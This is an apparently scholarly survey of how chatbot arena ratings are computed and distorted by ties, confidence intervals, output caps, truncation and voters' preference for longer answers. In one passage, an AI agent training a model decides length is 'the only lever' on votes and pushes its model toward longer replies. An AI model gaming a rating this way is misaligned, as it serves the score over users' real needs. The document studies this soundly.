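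Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested whether a tie shows that two models are equally strong. They went through three sets of Arena battles in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. They did this with four rating systems, including Elo and a version of Bradley-Terry that updates after each battle. Skipping the updates for ties improved the predictions by 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the system, even though the systems still had to predict ties. Skipping the same number of randomly chosen updates didn't help.

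Ties seemed to depend more on the question than on the gap between the models' ratings. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts. Ties were 37% more likely for the easiest prompts and 35% more likely for the most objective ones. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, two models of very different strength can both answer correctly. The rating gap hardly mattered, except that ties were slightly less common among the most unequal pairs. This contradicts the idea behind both Rao-Kupper and Davidson that ties mainly reflect closeness in strength.

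Predictions improved only slightly. For Bradley-Terry on battles with web search, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. The test used ratings updated one battle at a time, so it doesn't show that Arena's fit to all votes at once would improve. But Bakshi and colleagues found that ties depend on more than strength. Different versions of the same model tied in 44% of votes, compared with 35% for unrelated models, and most of the difference remained when they compared pairs with similar rating gaps.

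Counting a tie as half a win looks like the weakest way to treat ties if the aim is to measure strength, because it pulls two models' ratings together even when the prompt was too easy to separate them. This probably affects the gaps between ratings more than the order of the models, so gaps from two arenas with different rules for ties aren't directly comparable.

### Confidence intervals and rank spread

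After dropping Elo, Chatbot Arena used the bootstrap to calculate its confidence intervals. In each round, it drew a new set of votes at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, and fitted the ratings again. After many rounds, the middle 95% of a model's ratings formed its confidence interval.

In their 2024 paper, Chiang and colleagues preferred a direct formula, the "sandwich" estimator, which gave narrower confidence intervals in large samples. It uses the differences between the actual votes and the predictions, and it remains valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong. In that case, the interval describes the uncertainty in the best-fitting rating, so it can be narrow even when a single rating describes the model poorly. In simulations, the intervals contained the true ratings about as often as they should, but the simulated votes followed the Bradley-Terry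 formula.

LMArena calculates its rankings with *Arena-Rank*, an open-source Python package that replaced older code the company no longer maintained. The package includes the reweighting for models with fewer battles and calculates confidence intervals with a formula instead of the bootstrap. This and other changes made it more than 30 times faster.

The announcement includes a short program that anyone can run on a public set of votes from 2025. It gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a rating of 1,124, with an interval from 1,118 to 1,131. An earlier preview gets 1,098, with an interval from 1,082 to 1,114, so the final version is clearly ahead. But Arena publishes only some of its voting data, so outsiders can check the method more easily than the current ranking.

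Arena lists two kinds of rank for each model. The raw rank is its place in order of rating, with no shared places. The rank spread is the range of places compatible with the confidence intervals, which Arena calculates as follows:

- The best rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above this model's interval.
- The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of this model's interval.

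In the September ranking, Claude Fable 5.1 Max was third with a rating of 1,504 plus or minus 11, an interval of 1,493 to 1,515. No other model's interval was entirely above this range, so it could have been first. But ten other models in IT之家's table had intervals extending above 1,493, so it could also have been eleventh or lower. Claude Fable 5, the official leader, had a narrower interval but could still have been sixth.

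Two models can be distinguishable even when their intervals overlap. Suppose they are 8 points apart and each has a margin of 5 points. Their intervals overlap, but if the errors are independent, the margin on the difference is about 7 points, so the higher-rated model is probably better.

The opposite mistake is also possible because the ranking contains so many models. With 427 intervals at the 95% level, about 21 would miss the true rating even if the method worked perfectly. For ranking, Chiang and colleagues proposed wider intervals designed to cover all the models at once. The example in Arena-Rank uses ordinary intervals for individual models.

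### What the ratings assume

The formula gives each model a single strength for all prompts. But a model's lead can depend heavily on the topic, as GPT-4's did against Llama-2-70b-chat. An overall rating averages these differences, weighted by how often people ask about each topic, so it may be a poor guide for someone with a particular use in mind.

The usual margin of error also treats votes as independent. But people vote more than once, and someone who likes short answers will probably like them every time. In the battles Chen and colleagues studied, the most active 1% of voters, identified by network address, cast 22% of the votes. Suppose 50 people cast 20 votes each, and any two votes by the same person have a correlation of 0.05. The margin for those 1,000 votes would be about 30 points instead of 22. The sandwich formula doesn't correct for this unless it groups votes by person.

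Finally, the method assumes that strengths stay constant, so a vote from last year counts as much as one from today. That is reasonable for a model whose weights are fixed, but companies can change a model on their servers without changing its name. Chen and colleagues judged that 23 of the 129 model names in their data could refer to a changing model. If such a model improves, its rating averages the old and new versions. A method that updates after each vote, like Elo, would follow the change, but as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, its ratings would never stop fluctuating.

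## Output caps, truncation and hidden text

The Bradley-Terry calculation treats each vote as a comparison of two models, but the voter judges only the text on the screen. The site can change which answer wins by stopping one partway, asking both models to be brief or hiding pages of reasoning.

### Four ways to handle length

An output cap limits how many tokens a model may write in one answer. When the model reaches the cap, the text stops, often in the middle of a sentence. Sites set caps because every token costs money, voters don't like to wait, and models occasionally fail to stop. A cap hurts models that write long answers, especially if the most important part comes at the end.

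A site can instead tell the models to stay under a word limit. The models can then fit their answers to the limit, so voters usually compare two complete answers, though not the ones the models would normally have written. The limit helps models that are good at being concise and hurts those that win votes with detail.

The third approach is to hide or collapse part of the text. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a site can show only the final answer. Long reasoning then improves the answer without adding to what the voter has to read.

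A site can cut both answers to the same length. Voters then compare only the openings, which favours models that put the main point first.

Suppose model A writes 600 tokens (about 450 words) and model B would write 3,000 (about 2,250 words).

| Treatment | What the voter sees from A | What the voter sees from B |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | The whole answer | The whole answer, five times as long as A's |
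| Cap of 2,048 tokens | The whole answer | The first 68% of the answer, 3.4 times as long as A's |
| Instruction to stay under 450 words | Much the same answer | A new, shorter answer |
| Hidden reasoning, if 2,400 of B's tokens are reasoning | The whole answer | A 600-token final answer |
| Both cut to 600 tokens | The whole answer | The first 20% of the answer |

Under the cap, the result depends on what was in B's last 952 tokens. If the user asked for 30 gift ideas, B still contains about 20 and may win. If the user asked for a program, B's code may not run without its last third. Cutting both answers to 600 tokens makes them equally long but leaves only one finished.

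An output cap can do the most damage when hidden reasoning counts toward it. If a model needs 2,400 tokens of reasoning before it answers, a cap of 2,048 stops it before it starts the answer. The site then has to show a blank response, discard the battle or make the model answer anyway.

### A cap on hidden reasoning

In their research arena, Huang and colleagues capped each answer at 2,048 new tokens and hid the reasoning from voters. If a model ran out of tokens while still reasoning, the arena ended the reasoning and had the model write a final answer.

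Typical answers were far shorter than the cap. In the first round, the median answer was 519 tokens for the model trained by GPT-6 Astra and 61 for the one trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But the model trained by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had learned from long examples of reasoning, and in 8.6% of its answers the reasoning used up the limit. In those cases, the arena forced an answer and showed it to voters.

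The Muse-trained model scored highest of the ten on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, but ranked eighth in the arena's votes. Huang and colleagues conclude that benchmarks and human votes measure different things, since long reasoning followed by a short answer can help on a benchmark and hurt in an arena. However, the model could write 32,768 tokens on AIME, sixteen times the arena's cap, and got a second attempt with 65,536 if it ran out. Part of the gap between the two rankings may therefore come from the arena's settings rather than from what voters like.

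The forced answers probably explain only a small part of the low rating. If the model lost every battle in which it gave a forced answer, and would otherwise have won half of those battles, its win rate would fall by 4.3 percentage points, or about 30 rating points. After adjustment for length and formatting, the model was 157 points behind the best of the ten.

NVIDIA's own version of the model, which served as a reference, avoided the problem because it ran with reasoning off. NVIDIA recommends turning reasoning on, so the arena rating doesn't measure the model in its recommended setting.

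A token cap can also be uneven when models come from different developers. Each developer splits text into tokens in its own way, so 2,048 tokens may hold more words from one model than from another. All the models in this arena shared a base model, which made the cap more even than it would be on a public site.

### Answers that never finish

The opposite problem is an answer that doesn't end. The base model in Huang and colleagues' experiment had never learned to use the token that ends an answer, so every agent had to train its model to stop. In the first two days, the agents often saw endless answers in their own tests. An output cap limits the length of these answers, but the voter may still get 2,048 tokens of repetition.

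In a help page updated in March 2026, Arena describes a known bug that can keep a model generating text without making progress. It advises users to press the stop button, reload the page or wait. If none of these works, it suggests starting a new chat, which loses the earlier conversation.

Arena doesn't give an output cap on that page or explain whether a vote counts after a user has stopped one of the answers. If it does count, the voter may have compared a finished answer with a fragment. If the user starts a new chat without voting, the failure doesn't affect the model's rating, so a model that often fails to finish could be rated higher than its users' experience would justify.

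### Word limits

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 models in ten Indian languages, using prompts written by native speakers. Three paid workers judged each of 21,690 pairs of answers, and the majority decided. Because the workers read the answers on smartphones, the researchers told the models to stay within 300 words and truncated answers when necessary.

The longer answer had a slight advantage, which grew with the difference in length up to 100 words and then shrank. Watts and colleagues suggest that very long answers may have contained gibberish because the models were weak in these languages. That is plausible, since workers complained of many grammatical errors in Odia and Tamil.

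Truncation could also explain the drop. An answer more than 100 words longer than its rival is more likely to have hit the 300-word limit and lost its ending. The published curve pools complete and truncated answers, so it can't show which explanation is right. Plotting the two groups separately would help, because if gibberish is the cause, the advantage should also shrink for complete answers.

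GPT-4 judged the same pairs and favoured longer answers slightly less than the workers did. When the answers differed by 40 to 100 words, it chose the longer one about 60% of the time. But the researchers had told GPT-4 not to let length influence its verdict, and the workers' written guidelines for comparing answers didn't mention length. The result therefore doesn't show that people would favour longer answers more than GPT-4 would if both had the same instructions.

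A word limit can also put short answers at a disadvantage. In *Language Model Council*, Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024) asked 20 models for advice on 100 personal dilemmas, such as family conflicts, and had the same models judge the answers. The prompt suggested a 250-word limit. The researchers cut longer answers at the end of a sentence within the limit and left shorter ones unchanged.

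Sixteen of the models averaged between 207 and 236 words. The other four averaged less than 190 and took the bottom four places. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 115 words and came last, while its predecessor, Gemini 1.0 Pro, averaged 228 and came fourth. When Zhao and colleagues excluded the models that had stayed well under the limit, the judges' preference for length was no longer significant.

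The 250-word limit seems to have worked as a target. It removed most of the length differences among models that used the available space, but Gemini 1.5 Pro stopped at 115 words and did badly. Its advice may also have been worse, so the ranking doesn't prove that it lost votes because its answers were short. The judges were also LLMs, but when Zhao and colleagues asked 102 people to compare answers from nine of the models, the council's ranking matched the human ranking better than any single judge's did. That supports the ranking as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length.

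Cutting a response at the end of a sentence also makes the missing text harder to notice. A reader who sees half a sentence knows that the answer is incomplete and may blame either the site or the model. If the last sentence is complete, the reader may think that the model left out a conclusion.

### Two tests of truncation on machines

Two studies tested truncation more directly, but both concern machines.

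In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) shortened copies of 25 complete answers, which averaged 485 words, by cutting each at a sentence boundary to about 40% of its length. Five LLM judges then compared each complete answer with its shortened copy and chose the complete one in 88% to 100% of cases.

A judge that always picked the longer text would also have scored 100%. Soumik therefore ran a second test on 50 pairs in which one answer was mostly a padded version of the other, with no new facts. Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer answer 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so by 40 points. GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter answer by 12 points. Because GPT-4o and Claude didn't favour length in the padded pairs, they seem to have rejected the truncated answers for their missing content. For Llama and Gemini, length alone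 could explain much of the truncation result.

Even so, Soumik's truncated answer was always the shorter of the two, whereas an answer that hits an output cap is normally longer than the one it is compared with. In the worked example, the voter chooses between a complete answer of 600 tokens and an incomplete one of 2,048. If voters like both length and completeness, those preferences favor different answers, and Soumik's test can't show which preference is stronger.

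The other study, *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), suggests that much of the evidence about which answer people prefer is near the beginning of the answers. The researchers trained reward models, which learn to score answers from records of which of two answers a judge preferred. They cut both answers in every training pair to the same percentage of their length but kept the original verdict, then tested the models on a standard set of comparisons called RewardBench. The table shows how often the models gave the better answer a higher score.

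| Training data and test | Full answers | 50% kept | 40% kept | 33% kept | 25% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork data, all tests | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| Skywork data, chat only | 80.7% | 73.2% | 70.4% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Skywork data, reasoning only | 70.4% | 77.7% | 81.0% | 70.6% | 74.5% |
| Human-written answers (SHP), all tests | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

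With the Skywork data, a reward model trained on 40% of each answer was as accurate overall as one trained on the full text. Its accuracy on reasoning was more than ten points higher, but its accuracy on chat, the category closest to ordinary arena use, was about ten points lower. Qi and colleagues got a flatter result with SHP, a dataset in which people wrote the answers and chose between them, so the pattern isn't limited to text from language models.

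### What this means for human votes

The reward-model results fit the idea that voters decide early, but don't prove it. The judges who supplied the verdicts had the full answers. A good answer may be good from start to finish, so a reward model could predict the verdict from the first half even if people read to the end.

Cutting by percentage also preserves relative length. If one answer has 1,000 tokens and the other has 400, cutting both to 40% leaves 400 and 160, so the first is still 2.5 times as long. A reward model could have used that difference. Cutting both answers to a common length would remove it, and an output cap would reduce it while leaving only one answer incomplete.

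There is little direct evidence on how people vote when a site has cut an answer short. Huang and colleagues know how often one model ran out of tokens, but the model's rating combines those answers with the rest. Watts and colleagues had people judge truncated text, but didn't separate it from complete text in their length curve. It isn't safe to assume that voters penalize every cut, or that they hardly notice.

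An arena could settle the question with an experiment. It would collect pairs in which one complete answer is longer than the cap and randomly assign each pair to one of these displays:

- both answers in full
- the longer answer cut at the cap, in the middle of a sentence
- the longer answer cut at the last complete sentence, with no notice
- the longer answer cut at the same place, with a notice that text is missing
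- both answers cut to the same length

Because the display is assigned at random, a difference between displays in how often the longer-writing model wins would show the effect of the cut. Another display could use an answer that the same model wrote to fit the cap. Comparing it with the cut answer of the same length would help separate the value of a proper ending from the value of length. The results should also be broken down by kind of prompt, because a missing ending matters more in a program than in a list of ideas.

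A large arena could collect enough votes for this experiment. It would need about 1,600 decisive votes per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a change in win rate from 50% to 55%, or about 2,400 battles per display if a third of battles end without a winner. The site could show the missing text after the vote, so users would still get their full answer.

### Measuring the text that voters saw

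Anyone studying how length affects votes has to measure the text that was visible when the person voted, because the full conversation may include text added later. Suppose someone votes for A after reading 500 tokens from A and 300 from B, then asks another question. If A adds 200 tokens and B adds 900, the totals are 700 for A and 1,200 for B. An analyst using those totals would count the vote as a win for the shorter answer, although the voter chose the longer one.

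Conversations on compar:IA continue after the vote often enough to matter. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 decisive votes on French conversations and found that 15,357 of the conversations, or 11.2%, had continued after the vote. They rebuilt each conversation as it stood at the vote, without the later text. A separate check against the original data found no later text in any of their measurements. They could then estimate how votes relate to features such as length and bold type, using only what users could see when they voted.

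The researchers also had to remove hidden reasoning. Some records stored it in a separate field, which the researchers ignored. Others included it with the answer but enclosed it in a pair of tags, so the researchers deleted the tagged passage and kept the rest. If only one tag was present, they kept only the text before it.

Zilinskas and colleagues also looked for votes in which a model's last message contained reasoning but no final answer, the failure that Huang and colleagues had to work around. They found none. Their check would have missed answers that stopped halfway, because those still contain visible text. Untagged reasoning could also have been counted as part of an answer.

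Their measure of length may include text that voters never saw. They took formatting and vocabulary from the cleaned text, but calculated length by adding up token counts already stored in the data. If those counts include hidden reasoning, a model that reasoned for 2,000 tokens and answered in 300 would be recorded as having written 2,300, although the voter saw only 300. Running the same token counter over the visible text of every answer would avoid this problem.

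## How often the longer answer wins, and why

In the arena run by Huang and colleagues, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Between two models, a 72% win rate would mean a rating gap of about 164 points, roughly six times the gap between first and tenth place on Arena in November 2026. But longer answers differ from shorter ones in many other ways, so the figure alone doesn't show that people choose answers because they are longer.

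### Three explanations

Longer answers may contain more of what the user asked for. If someone asks how to prepare for a job interview, one model may give five useful suggestions and another may give only two. Five suggestions take more words, but the voter prefers them for their content.

Voters may also take length as a sign of effort or knowledge. A voter who doesn't check the facts might pick the answer that looks more thorough, and padding would then win votes.

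Or length may not influence votes at all. If stronger models happen to write more, their answers will be longer and win more often, even if voters ignore length. Model strength would then be a confounder, affecting both answer length and votes.

All three explanations could be partly true, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Same content, more words | Two answers from the same model | Question with a one-word answer |
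|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers contain more | No advantage | Longer answer wins if it adds something useful | No advantage |
| Voters take length as a sign of effort | Longer answer wins | Longer answer wins | Longer answer wins |
| Stronger models write more | No advantage | No advantage | No advantage if both models know the answer |

Removing the effect of length from a ranking makes it fairer if longer answers win because people vote for padding, but if they win because people vote for useful content, it penalises the models that provide more of it.

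### Length in the first round of RSI Arena

Huang and colleagues tested whether AI agents can train other models. Ten agents, each running on a different model such as GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 3.8 Flash, started from the same NVIDIA base model, which had about 30 billion parameters and no training as an assistant. Each agent had six days, 1,000 hours of GPU time and $300 for its own running costs. The agents chose the training data and methods. From the third day of voting, the ten resulting models also competed against NVIDIA's own assistant version of the base model.

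Length is easier to study here than in Arena, where models differ in size and pretraining. These ten models differed only in the changes the agents had made to them.

The 72% figure comes from 999 decisive votes between answers of different lengths. When the longer answer was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, it won 57% of the time. When it was more than 6.7 times as long, it won 81%. Each of these groups has between 88 and 220 votes, so the margins of error are 5 to 10 percentage points. Of the two results, only the 57% is consistent with an even split.

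The widest gaps in length probably come largely from a few models that often gave very short answers. About a fifth of the answers from the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and about a quarter from the model trained by Step 5 Preview, had fewer than 150 characters, roughly a sentence or two. These were two of the three lowest-rated models. If their answers were also poor in other ways, the 81% partly reflects those other flaws.

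Longer answers also tend to have more formatting. Huang and colleagues estimated the effects of length, headings, lists and bold type together. In the first round of voting, lists and bold type had larger effects than length, and the estimate for length was too uncertain to rule out zero. In the second round, length had the largest effect and bold type had none. The first round probably had too few votes to separate the features, so the 72% is best read as the advantage of answers that are both longer and more heavily formatted.

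The pattern isn't limited to general chat. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that winning answers to clinical questions were also systematically longer.

### Do stronger models simply write more?

Huang and colleagues also tested the models on 20 benchmarks. They measured each model's capability by how far its scores had moved from the base model's towards those of NVIDIA's version. Across the ten models, this measure has a rank correlation of about 0.5 with median answer length, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With only ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The more capable models may have written somewhat longer answers, but the evidence is weak.

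A better test controls for which model wrote each answer. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) does this with people's ratings of AI responses, and also controls for the prompt and the response's position. A response one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, and length had the strongest association with ratings of all the features studied. The corresponding increase for lists and headings was 1.93 points, while refusals and disclaimers lowered the score by 2.14 points.

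A general tendency for stronger models to write more can't explain that result. But a model may write a longer response when it has more to say, so the result fits both other explanations.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, told GPT-4 to write either concise or detailed answers, which people then compared with GPT-4 reference answers. In one comparison the reference was GPT-4's standard answer, and in the other it was in the same length range as the answer being tested.

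| GPT-4's instruction | Win rate against the standard answer | Win rate against an answer from the same length band |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% |

The detailed version's win rate against the standard answer was 51 percentage points higher than the concise version's. GPT-4 wrote all the answers, so model strength can't explain the difference. When each version was compared with a reference answer from the same length band, the difference fell to 26 points. Length could still explain some of that, because the bands were 200 words wide and a 50-word answer could be compared with a 190-word one.

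Hu and colleagues argue that length helps mainly because longer answers carry more information. To test this, they repeated GPT-4's answer three times, which tripled its length without adding information. The repeated version won less than half of its comparisons with the original. However, the judge was GPT-4, not a person. Verbatim repetition is also an obvious fault, and a voter who would reject it might still be impressed by an answer padded with plausible sentences.

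### What happened when the models changed length

In the second stage of Huang and colleagues' experiment, each agent had three more days to improve its model. Each received the records of its own model's battles (between 213 and 276 per model), which included both answers and the vote but not the opponent's name. The accompanying description didn't mention that longer answers tended to win, but one agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and changed its model's instructions and training answers to encourage longer responses.

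A second arena then compared the ten new models and NVIDIA's version, which hadn't changed and so provided a common reference for the two rounds. Because the models' answers had changed in length by very different amounts, the two rounds form a kind of natural experiment.

The table shows six of the ten models. The raw gap is the model's rating minus that of NVIDIA's version, based on votes alone. The adjusted gap also accounts for length and formatting. A negative number means the model rated lower than NVIDIA's version.

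| Agent that trained the model | Median answer, in tokens | Raw gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61 → 508 | −386 → −81 | −207 → −35 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 342 → 460 | −199 → −102 | −92 → −24 |
| Kimi K3 | 394 → 468 | −220 → −205 | −112 → −125 |
| Step 5 Preview | 326 → 322 | −246 → −155 | −160 → −62 |
| GLM-5.3 | 523 → 414 | −118 → −133 | −70 → −61 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 519 → 305 | −21 → −93 | +1 → +7 |

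The DeepSeek-trained model made the largest gain. Its typical answer became eight times as long, and its raw gap shrank by 305 points and its adjusted gap by 172. The adjustment is meant to remove the advantage of length, so either the new answers were better in other ways or the adjustment didn't remove enough.

The gain that remains after adjusting for length could reflect a real improvement in the model or an error in the adjustment. The agent had also trained the model on winning answers from its battles and on additional code data, and had told it not to refuse harmless requests. The model's score on a programming benchmark, which doesn't depend on voters' preference for long answers, rose from 14.9% to 26.9%. But the estimated effect of length in the first round was less than half the estimate in the second. If the first estimate was too low, the first-round adjustment didn't compensate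 enough for the model's short answers, and the adjusted gain is overstated.

The Step-trained model gained 98 adjusted points while its median length hardly changed, so a model can win more votes without generally writing more. However, if the agent mainly fixed the quarter of answers that had been only a sentence or two, the model could have recovered many lost votes even though the median barely moved.

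The Astra-trained model kept its place only in the adjusted ratings after its median answer was shortened by about 40%. In the raw ratings, it fell 72 points further behind NVIDIA's version. In an extra round between three of the leading models, NVIDIA's version won 39 of its 65 battles against the Astra-trained model and lost 18. Voters apparently liked the shorter answers less, and the adjustment treats the resulting drop in rating as an effect of style.

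Of the ten models, those that wrote more than before generally gained votes, while those that wrote less generally gained few or lost some. The change in median length has a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the change in the raw gap and about 0.6 with the change in the adjusted gap. With only ten models, the adjusted correlation could be due to chance. The Kimi-trained model is one exception. Its answers grew by 19% and its adjusted gap widened by 13 points.

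This is better evidence than a single snapshot because it follows the same models over time, but it can't show that length caused the gains. Nobody assigned the lengths at random, and every agent changed other things at the same time. The agents also saw from the records of past battles where their models had refused needlessly, repeated themselves or stopped too early. Fixing an answer that stops too early makes it both longer and better.

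The comparison with NVIDIA's version adds another uncertainty, because that version's adjusted rating in the first round had a confidence interval from 990 to 1,200. An error in that rating would change all ten gains by the same amount, so the median gain of 28 points could easily be due to chance. Such an error wouldn't affect the correlations with length, which depend only on how the ten gains compare with each other.

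### Reversing the length difference

*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a controlled test with human judges. Fifty-one practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judged answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a client email or analysing a court order. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. For each task, the model was instructed to produce excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities, including precision, completeness and depth of analysis.

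The lawyers preferred the answer from the higher quality level in 66.9% of 1,530 comparisons, but the higher-level answer was longer 99.3% of the time. Excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. The result could therefore reflect the lawyers' ability to recognise quality, a preference for length, or both.

To separate the two, Yang and colleagues reversed the length difference. They kept the excellent answer and had Claude write a new version of the weaker one with this target:

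new length = 2 × length of the excellent answer − original length of the weaker answer

If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version of the weaker answer would have about 1,400, making it about 400 words longer than the excellent one. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 pairs that they had already seen in the original form.

| Comparison | Excellent answer wins when longer | Excellent answer wins when shorter |
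|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate (180 pairs) | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent against good (120 pairs) | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All 300 pairs | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The excellent answer's win rate fell by 26.7 percentage points (confidence interval 11 to 41), taking it from winning most comparisons to losing most of them.

Yang and colleagues used a simple model to estimate how much of the original preference was associated with length. Suppose that being longer adds *L* points to the excellent answer's win rate, being shorter subtracts *L*, and everything else about the answer adds *Q* in both cases:

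70.3 = 50 + *Q* + *L*

43.7 = 50 + *Q* − *L*

Solving these gives *L* = 13.3 and *Q* = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the amount by which the excellent answer's win rate originally exceeded 50% (13.3 of 20.3 percentage points). With answers of equal length, the excellent one would win 57% of the time. The confidence interval for length's share is wide, from about 44% to 94%.

Even this doesn't isolate a bias towards length. An answer with 1,400 words has room for points that the 600-word version left out. If Claude used the space for useful analysis, the lawyers who changed their minds were responding to substance, and *Q* changed even though the equations hold it constant. If Claude instead filled the space with repetition, the longer version may have been worse, and the estimate would then understate the lawyers' preference for length.

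The experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of a new draft and a second reading. As a control, Claude could also have rewritten the weaker answer at its original length, and the lawyers could have judged that pair again. Any change in their preferences would then show the effect of the new draft and second reading without added length.

Yang and colleagues divided the original comparisons into four groups by the difference in word count. From the smallest differences to the largest, the better answer won 64%, 67%, 71% and 66% of the time. The lack of a clear upward trend suggests that the lawyers responded to which answer was longer rather than to how much longer it was.

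The votes in Huang and colleagues' arena did show a trend, but over a much wider range of length ratios. At the largest gaps, one answer was more than 6.7 times as long as the other, while typical ratios in the legal tasks were between 1.4 and 2. A 60-token reply may be incomplete, but a legal memo half as long as the other can still cover the main points.

### Where the longer answer has little advantage

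*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) found almost no length effect. Fifteen models played characters in everyday social situations, such as two former colleagues meeting for coffee after one has become much more successful. Each model analysed what the characters were thinking and feeling, then continued the conversation. At least three trained annotators judged each pair of responses, and the majority decided the winner. The winner was longer in 51.05% of comparisons, and the median difference in length between winner and loser was three tokens.

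Wang and colleagues give three likely reasons. The replies were short, which made it easier to focus on their content. The annotators had detailed criteria instead of a single question about which answer was better. They also had to justify every preference in writing.

Unlike arena visitors, the annotators had to follow guidelines that gave them little reason to reward length. An analysis with a clear error about a character's state of mind lost regardless of its other merits, and one that was correct but redundant earned only a tie. Annotators couldn't just write that an answer was "more thorough" but had to point to something specific in the text.

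The task probably matters as well. The models had instructions to limit the character's speech to one to three sentences, and anything longer can easily sound wrong in a conversation over coffee. Because Social Arena differs from a public arena in its task, criteria and annotators, its result can't show which difference removed the length effect.

Yang and colleagues' study offers some evidence on the role of criteria, because the same lawyers also scored answers against detailed checklists. The higher-quality answer scored better only 54% of the time with checklists, compared with 67% when the lawyers chose between two answers. Since the higher-quality answer was nearly always longer, the checklists seem to have weakened the advantage of length. But they also weakened the preference for better work, so an arena that switched to checklists could lose useful information along with the bias.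 The lawyers' experience and care did not prevent a large change when the lengths were reversed, so choosing better-qualified voters may not be enough.

Some requests also leave little for a longer answer to add. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, collected 304 prompts for which a very short reply is enough. They fall into three groups:

- unclear messages, such as "it doesn't work", where the model should ask what the user means
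- questions with one short answer, such as the capital of Australia
- requests for a single line of code or a single command

Borisov and colleagues wrote the shortest adequate reply to each prompt and counted how many extra characters each of 76 models produced. The typical excess varied about tenfold between models. They cite earlier research in which people often preferred short answers for simple tasks, but they didn't collect votes themselves. Their prompts would make a good test for an arena. For example, if two replies both named the right capital city and voters still preferred the longer one, the reason could hardly be that it contained more of the information the user had asked for.

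The ratings in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* also fit the idea that people value length more when there is more to cover. The advantage of a longer response grew by 1.38 points for each standard deviation increase in prompt length, so it would be about 4.2 points for a prompt one standard deviation shorter than average, compared with 5.6 for a prompt of average length. It was also 1.68 points greater in conversations about controversial topics, where a longer response has room for more than one side. The advantage did not disappear for shorter prompts, but this does not rule out the need for more content as the whole explanation, because many short prompts make complex requests, such as asking for a business plan.

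### The experiment that is missing

It remains unclear how much people favor longer answers when the content stays the same. Soumik tested this on LLM judges by padding answers without adding facts, and the results varied widely between judges. None of the studies above ran such a test on human voters with randomly assigned lengths, and published experiments of that kind are hard to find.

To separate the effect of length from that of added detail, an arena could prepare two longer versions of a good answer, both the same length. One would say the same things in more words, and the other would add useful details. Editors would check that the padded version neither added nor removed facts. The site would then show each voter the original beside one of the longer versions, choosing the version and the screen positions at random.

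If voters care only about content, the detailed version should beat the original and the padded version should not. If they take length as a sign of effort, the padded version should also beat the original. The difference between the two longer versions' win rates would measure how much the extra details help at equal length. About 800 votes on the padded version, excluding ties, would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a 55% win rate from 50%.

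The result would still depend on how the editors padded the text. Clumsy repetition annoys readers, but they may not notice a fluent introduction or a restatement of the question. The experiment should therefore use padding that models produce, such as the generic caveats and opening compliments that Borisov and colleagues describe.

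## Adjusting ratings for length and formatting

Without an experiment that assigns length at random, an arena's operators can only adjust for length after collecting the votes. They estimate the advantage that longer or more heavily formatted answers tend to have, then subtract it from the ratings. Arena's text ranking and compar:IA both show adjusted ratings by default, and the adjustment can move a model by dozens of places. Whether it improves a ranking depends on why the longer answers were winning, which can't be determined from the votes alone.

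### If both answers were equally long

The method came from AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark of 805 instructions. For each instruction, an LLM judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares a model's answer with one from a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The model's score is its win rate.

Developers could raise a model's AlpacaEval score by making it write more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model beat its own normal answers 64.3% of the time when told to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% of the time when told to be concise.

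They therefore asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. To estimate this, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

log odds that the model wins = model term + length term + instruction term

The model term is the difference in strength between the model and the baseline. The instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The length term is:

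*φ* × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference)

The regression estimates *φ* separately for each model. Tanh flattens out as the length difference grows. It gives 0.76 for a difference of one standard deviation and 0.96 for two, so the second standard deviation adds only about a quarter as much as the first. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculated the prediction from the other two terms.

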